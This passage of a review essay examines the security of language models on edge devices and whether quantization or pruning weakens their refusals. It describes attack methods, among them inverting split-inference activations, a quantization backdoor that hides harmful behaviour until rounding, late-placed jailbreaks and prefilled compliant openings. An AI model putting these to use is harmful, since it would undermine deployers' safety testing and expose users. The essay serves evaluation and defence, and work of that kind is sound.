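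Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker could train a small decoder network to turn the numbers a phone sends to the server back into text. If the model is public, the attacker can generate unlimited training examples by running known text through the layers that produce those numbers. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but the server has to decrypt the numbers to use them. To hide the text from the server too, the phone can add random noise to the numbers before sending them.

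Hiding the words takes a lot of noise. Suppose two possible words differ by 0.02 in each of the 4,096 numbers, so the total distance between them is 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per number mostly cancels out for an attacker who compares all 4,096 numbers at once. To make the attacker choose wrongly between the two words about one time in six, the standard deviation has to be 0.64, or 32 times the difference in each number. The server's layers have to work from the same noisy numbers, so the answer gets worse too. Huang and colleagues say that noise strong enough to hide the words usually makes the model's output incoherent.

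Splitting the model later also helps. According to Huang and colleagues, reconstruction is trivial after 2 or 3 layers and difficult after 30 of 32, but by then the phone does over 90% of the work. They call a split around layers 12 to 16 the worst of both worlds for security. That seems too harsh, since by their own account an earlier split reveals more.

### When the attacker can hold the device

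Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that someone with physical or privileged software access to a device can copy the whole model from storage. Copying a public model like Gemma causes no loss, but copying a company's secret model is theft, and copying a model adapted to private data may also leak that data. Huang and colleagues argue that a LoRA file contains what was distinctive about the local data, so a thief could concentrate on those few megabytes and ignore the rest of the model.

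Friha, Ferrag and coauthors also warn that attackers can flip individual bits in memory through electrical interference, and that 4-bit weights are especially vulnerable. In the common format for signed integers, flipping the top bit of a 4-bit 3 turns it into −5. However, they compare this with flipping a less important bit of a 32-bit number, and flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.3 gives a number around 10³⁸. Quantization therefore also limits how much harm one flip can do.

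A trusted execution environment is a protected section of the processor that other software on the device can't read. It is usually too small and slow for a whole language model, so designers protect only part of the computation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe CoreGuard, which rearranges the model's weights so that a stolen copy fails without authorization from the protected section. KV-Shield similarly scrambles the key-value cache in ordinary memory, to keep attackers from reconstructing a conversation from it, and restores the order only inside the protected section.

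Such hardware can still leak information through its timing or power use, and Sen and Dasgupta add that many small chips lack it. In one attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, researchers worked out a model's architecture from the timing of operations on a phone's graphics processor. They were right 97.2% of the time even when the names of the operations were disguised.

Edge deployment also makes maintenance harder. A cloud provider can replace a faulty model or filter for all its users at once, whereas every phone, camera and gateway at the edge has to install the fix. Sen and Dasgupta report that such devices often run unpatched firmware for long periods. The update system can itself spread malicious software if it doesn't verify what it delivers.

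Zero-trust access rules are meant for networks like this. A device gets no privileges just for being on the network, so it has to prove its identity for each request and may use only the data and tools that the task requires. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) applies this idea to systems of several language models, with measures such as strong identification and access rules that depend on context. These rules can limit the damage from a compromised camera. They are less effective against prompt injection, because an assistant following injected instructions still has a valid identity and may have permission to do what the attacker wants. Checking a device's software before admitting the device also adds network traffic, and someone has to manage the keys.

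### Whether local processing protects privacy

When the whole model runs on the device, the cloud provider never receives the prompt, so it can't store the prompt, train on it, lose it in a breach or hand it to a court. This protection is strongest for an offline model on an encrypted phone with current software. A thief who gets into that phone gets one person's conversations, while a breach at a provider could expose those of millions of people.

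The benefit shrinks as the design moves away from that case. If a nearby server runs the model, the user has exchanged one outside operator for another, possibly one with a smaller security team. A hybrid system still sends the hardest requests to the cloud, which may well include the most sensitive ones, such as a long medical history. Split inference and federated learning leak information in the ways described above. A roadside camera also lacks the physical protection of a phone in someone's pocket.

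Sen and Dasgupta call it overly optimistic to assume that data is private because it never leaves the device in raw form. This is a fair criticism of federated learning, but it doesn't apply to a model that does no training and sends no data. Running a model locally protects privacy to the extent that the device works alone, and many of the designs that make large models practical at the edge require it to work with other machines.

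### Language models as security tools

Friha and colleagues also cite work that uses language models to defend other systems. Two examples are by survey coauthor Mohamed Amine Ferrag and his collaborators. SecureFalcon is a model with 121 million parameters that classifies C code as vulnerable or safe. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about 240 megabytes and would fit on almost any phone. CyberMetric is a set of up to 10,000 multiple-choice questions that tests what language models know about cybersecurity. Neither makes a language model at the edge harder to attack, although a tool like SecureFalcon could find flaws in the software around it. A model whose high CyberMetric score shows that it knows about prompt injection may still be unable to resist it.

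### Which defenses remain little studied

Research on protecting models that run on devices has concentrated on theft. Of the 44 defense papers from 2019 to 2025 that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, 27 are about protecting the model as intellectual property and 10 are about protecting data. Only 5 of the 44 concern language models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no paper on defending against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail, although 6 of the 17 attack papers they reviewed are about such inputs. Xu and colleagues likewise describe adversarial defenses for mobile devices as underexplored, along with secure and energy-efficient transmission between phones and servers.

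The count of zero suggests that few researchers have tested these defenses within a phone's memory and battery limits, but it is weaker evidence that no suitable defenses exist. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for papers that used phrases like "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so they would have missed a general defense such as StruQ, which might also work on a phone. They also excluded federated learning, where poisoning has received a lot of attention.

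Friha, Ferrag and coauthors also found no defenses against attacks on availability, which slow a device or drain its battery. Language models are an obvious target because their running time depends on the length of their output. The example model produces 14 tokens a second, so an input that makes it produce 4,000 tokens instead of 200 would keep a phone busy for nearly five minutes instead of 14 seconds. Limiting the length of answers would stop the simplest version of this attack, but it would also interrupt an agent that needs thousands of tokens for legitimate work.

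## What trustworthiness means, and whether compression weakens it

A language model system can be secure without being trustworthy. A bank can encrypt the connection to the model in its branches, verify the model file and keep every attacker out, but the model may still give women worse loan advice than men, and nobody may be able to find out why or who is responsible.

Researchers use "trustworthiness" for different sets of properties. Sen and Dasgupta base trustworthy edge AI on security, privacy and resilience, where resilience means that the system keeps working when a device fails or an attack succeeds. The works that Friha and colleagues cite also cover explainability, fairness, robustness, accountability and reliable information.

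A system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular output. A nurse who gets an urgent warning from a bedside device may need to know whether the patient's pulse or a loose sensor caused it. Asking the language model isn't enough, because its explanation is also generated text and may not match what changed its answer. A more direct method is to alter one input at a time and run the model again. Testing 20 readings this way, with 50-token answers, takes about 70 seconds on a phone that generates 14 tokens a second.

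Fairness concerns differences between groups of people. One common measure, the equalized odds difference, compares a model's decisions about groups A and B:

EOD = max(|TPR_A − TPR_B|, |FPR_A − FPR_B|)

For loans, TPR is the share of qualified applicants the model approves, and FPR is the share of unqualified applicants it approves. If the model approves 90% of qualified men, 80% of qualified women and 5% of unqualified applicants of either sex, the difference is 0.10. A model that rejects everyone scores a perfect 0, so the score means little unless the model also gives useful answers.

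A robust model handles inputs unlike its training data, whether they come from an attacker or from ordinary use. For a voice assistant in a car, such inputs include road noise and unfamiliar accents. Reliable information means that the model's factual statements are true and current. A technician using an offline model can't check its answer against the manufacturer's latest manual.

Accountability means that someone can establish what happened and answer for it. This is harder at the edge than in a data center. One company may have trained the model, another compressed it and a third built the app, while a telephone company owns the server. Sen and Dasgupta list reduced central logging as a privacy effect of unreliable connections. Reduced logging could also leave an investigator with little to examine after an accident.

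### Guidance and the EU AI Act

Friha and colleagues offer best practices for responsible deployment but don't name any in their abstract. They cite the EU AI Act, so they considered it relevant to these systems, but the citation doesn't show which duties they thought it placed on a phone maker or a network operator.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about five weeks before the survey came out, but none of its obligations applied yet. The adopted text banned certain practices from February 2025 and placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most other rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so they may apply later than originally planned.

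Huang and colleagues name the Act among the legal concerns that deter companies from using cloud AI. Moving AI to the edge probably does little to ease this concern, because the Act's obligations depend mainly on what a system is for and who supplies it. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk whether it runs in a data center or on a laptop.

### The first broad test of compressed models

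Developers usually evaluate a chat model at full precision, while people run a 4-bit copy on their phones and laptops, which a third party may have made with a single command. As Kaya points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), people usually check only that the copy is still capable. That check doesn't show whether the copy still refuses the same requests.

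Friha and colleagues cite an early and unusually broad study of whether compression weakens trustworthiness, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). In it, Hong, Duan and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA2 Chat and Vicuna. They quantized the models with GPTQ and AWQ, and pruned them with SparseGPT, with Wanda and by simply removing the smallest weights. Each pruning method removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster.

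The team scored each model from 0 to 100 on stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three types of robustness. The robustness tests used deliberately altered inputs, unfamiliar kinds of text, and misleading examples in the prompt. For comparison, the team also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Quantizing a model to 8 bits halves its size, and no score fell by as much as 3 points. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three of the trust dimensions, so the choice of method mattered a great deal even at the same compression rate. Hong and colleagues then quantized LLaMA2 Chat to lower precision, and at 4 bits its scores stayed within 5 points of the original model's on every dimension.

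Some scores rose after compression. On ethics, which tests whether a model recognizes immoral actions, LLaMA2 Chat went from 54.1 to 76.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 62.8 with 4-bit AWQ, partly because the 4-bit model refused fewer questions. The gain did not appear at 8 or 3 bits, so it looks more like a chance result of particular rounding errors than a benefit of using fewer bits. The 8-bit GPTQ model also scored as fairer when predicting people's incomes, but it did so by refusing more than half the questions.

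At 3 bits, the model compressed with GPTQ lost about 50 points on toxicity and 30 on unfamiliar text, but only about 8 on MMLU. In the toxicity test, it responded to 80% of the prompts despite instructions not to produce toxic content, compared with 10% to 60% for the higher-precision versions. AWQ did much better, losing 3 points on MMLU and about 10 on fairness, its worst dimension.

Hong and colleagues concluded that a general benchmark can't replace a safety test, and later work supports this. Their reassuring result at 4 bits is less certain, because it comes from models released in 2023 that are several times larger than those most phones run now, and larger models are generally easier to quantize.

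### Why safety might suffer first

Huang and colleagues argue that efficiency and security conflict at the edge, which they call the "Security-Efficiency Paradox". A pruning program, for example, keeps the weights that matter most for ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests. Suppose a group of weights matters for only one text in a thousand. If removing it doubles the model's error on that text, the average error rises by 0.1%, so the program treats the weights as expendable. The pruned model still writes fluently but may have lost some of its ability to refuse harmful requests.

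Pruning may also remove the attention heads that carry instructions forward from the start of a long conversation. Huang and colleagues warn that recent text would then outweigh earlier safety rules, which would help an attacker who puts a jailbreak near the end. They expect repeated local training to weaken safety too, because LoRA updates that teach a model a factory's jargon would gradually override its refusals.

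The argument about pruning is plausible and fits the losses that Hong and colleagues measured, but the evidence is mixed. According to Hong and colleagues, *Pruning for Protection*, one of the works that Huang and colleagues cite for the argument, found improved resistance to jailbreaks.

Huang and colleagues argue that in quantized models, rounding errors build up from layer to layer and can amplify a small change an attacker makes to the input. But there is no obvious reason why rounding errors alone would favor compliance over refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero. An error of −0.1 turns a refusal at 0.05 into compliance, and an error of +0.1 turns compliance at −0.05 into a refusal. An attacker can search for inputs where the error leads to compliance, so the risk from attacks could grow even if the average refusal rate stayed the same.

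Someone who publishes a model can also choose the errors that quantization introduces. Kaya and others cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave safely at full precision but harmfully after quantization. The attack works because many different weights round to the same value. On a grid with a spacing of 0.10, everything from 0.26 to 0.34 becomes 0.30. An attacker can adjust the weights within such ranges until the original passes its safety tests, without changing the harmful quantized version, so testing only the original would miss the problem.

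### Ten prompts per model

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on six small models. They gave each one ten malicious prompts and counted any answer that wasn't a clear refusal as a failure. Five of the models allow a comparison between full precision and 4 bits:

| Model | Refused at full precision | Refused at 4 bits | Time per token at full precision | Time per token at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
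| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 83.4 ms | 47.0 ms |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 43.1 ms | 95.5 ms |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 36.4 ms | 68.9 ms |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 102.6 ms | 165.1 ms |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 57.0 ms | 84.6 ms |

Huang and colleagues are wrong to say that these results validate the paradox. The refusal rate changed in three cases, each time by a single prompt, and two of those changes were improvements. In total, the models refused 39 of 50 prompts at full precision and 40 of 50 at 4 bits. Even perfect scores prove little with so few prompts, since a model that complies with a quarter of such requests would still refuse ten in a row about 6% of the time.

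The evidence for the efficiency half of the paradox is not much stronger. Quantization cut memory use by 34% to 70%, but four of the five models became slower. Huang and colleagues suggest that the 4-bit software added more work than it saved. They nevertheless describe Gemma-2-2B's slowdown from 36.4 to 68.9 milliseconds as a 47% improvement.

Phi-3.5-mini had the highest MMLU score and by far the lowest refusal rate, and Huang and colleagues present it as an example of the paradox. At one point they say quantization disabled its guardrails, and later they call the weakness architectural. The second explanation fits their data better, because the model refused only two of ten prompts even before quantization.

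The sixth model, Llama-3.2-3B, is a 4-bit version in both of the survey's result tables. It used 2.10 GB of memory each time, whereas 3 billion parameters at 16 bits would take about 6 GB. The two rows therefore accidentally repeat one test, and the differences between them give a rough idea of the noise. The time per token differed by 14% and the privacy score by 2.2 points. After quantization, the privacy scores of three of the other five models changed by less than 2.2 points, and those of the other two improved by about 4 points.

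A more basic problem is that the privacy test can't show whether a model memorized its training data. Huang and colleagues put 30 marker strings into the model's context, the text it is currently reading, and measured whether it predicted them more easily than random strings. This measures how well the model picks up on something it has just seen, but they interpret Phi-3.5-mini's low score as a sign that it memorized its training data. To test for memorization, they would have had to train a model on the marker strings and then test it without those strings in its context.

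### Larger tests disagree about the direction

Two studies from 2026 are large enough to detect real changes, and both found some. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality held up or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 combinations that used GPTQ or AWQ. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell 68 points with GPTQ and 62 with AWQ.

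Kadadekar used one AI model to judge the answers and a second to check 11,470 of the labels. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, and all the dangerous cases still counted as dangerous under the second judge's labels. The quality measurements are less convincing. For the AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the score that compares the model's text with a reference answer rose by 8 points. A 4-bit copy is unlikely to be that much better than its original, so a stricter quality check might have caught some of these failures.

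Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that compression can raise or lower compliance with harmful requests. In one experiment, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of 562 requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. In the other, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a prewritten opening. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. That isn't clearly an improvement, because its refusal rate for harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either experiment.

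To find out why, Kaya computed the rounding error E for every weight W that the software had quantized, and built models with weights W + aE. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. Kaya also built models with errors of the same size in shuffled or random patterns. The shuffled and random versions had an average shift in behavior close to zero, and the reversed errors shifted behavior in the opposite direction from the 4-bit copy, although neither reversed result was significant by itself. If any disturbance of that size weakened refusals, all of these models should have shifted the same way. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama, whose three shuffled versions averaged about half the 4-bit copy's shift.

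A 4-bit format has no fixed effect on safety, and two copies of the same model can behave differently. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The studies also used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. They agree about Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the llama.cpp software. It changed refusals by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's tests and had no significant effect in Kaya's.

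Compressing the key-value cache carries a similar risk. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B's rate fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, but about 22 refusals became compliance, partly offset by 15 changes in the other direction. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

The choice of model can matter more than the number of bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models on harmful medical requests. At 16 bits, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than any change that quantization caused. Meditron-7B, a medical model without instruction tuning, had the lowest rate, which fell to 7.3% at 4 bits. A hospital that chose it for its medical knowledge would have a serious problem even without compressing it.

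### What a sufficient test needs

A test should give the same prompts, hundreds of them, to the original model and to the exact version people will run. In Kaya's first experiment, 4-bit quantization changed the labels of up to 18.5% of the answers, in both directions. If a fifth of the labels change, a study needs about 155 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 10 percentage points, and about 625 for a shift of 5. With ten prompts, the statistical test Kaya used can't detect a shift smaller than 60 points.

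A test of compression also needs a baseline for meaningless label changes. Kaya used 8-bit copies, which changed the labels of 3% to 10% of answers without significantly changing the overall rate. Some prompts should be harmless requests that look harmful, so that a model doesn't get credit for refusing everything. People should also check a sample of the labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase in harmful answers was 6 points based on the AI judge's labels and 19 points based on Kaya's, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. Kaya was the only human labeler, so a second one would have helped.

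Testers should also vary the text that methods like GPTQ use to choose their rounding. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes a test with just ten handwritten examples that contain nothing openly toxic but encourage obedience. Measuring perplexity can't replace these tests. When Kaya applied only half of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error, perplexity on the original model's own answers rose by about 0.5%, but the share of jailbreaks the model complied with had already fallen by 5.8 points.

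Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the layers that matter most for safety at 16 bits and adding a safety measure to the pruning criterion. Both ideas are sensible, but their experiment tested neither. Kaya tried a mix of 4-bit and 6-bit weights that was not designed around safety, and Qwen2.5-3B's shift remained. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since none of the 8-bit copies showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this takes about 3.2 GB instead of 1.7 GB and roughly halves the maximum speed on a phone.
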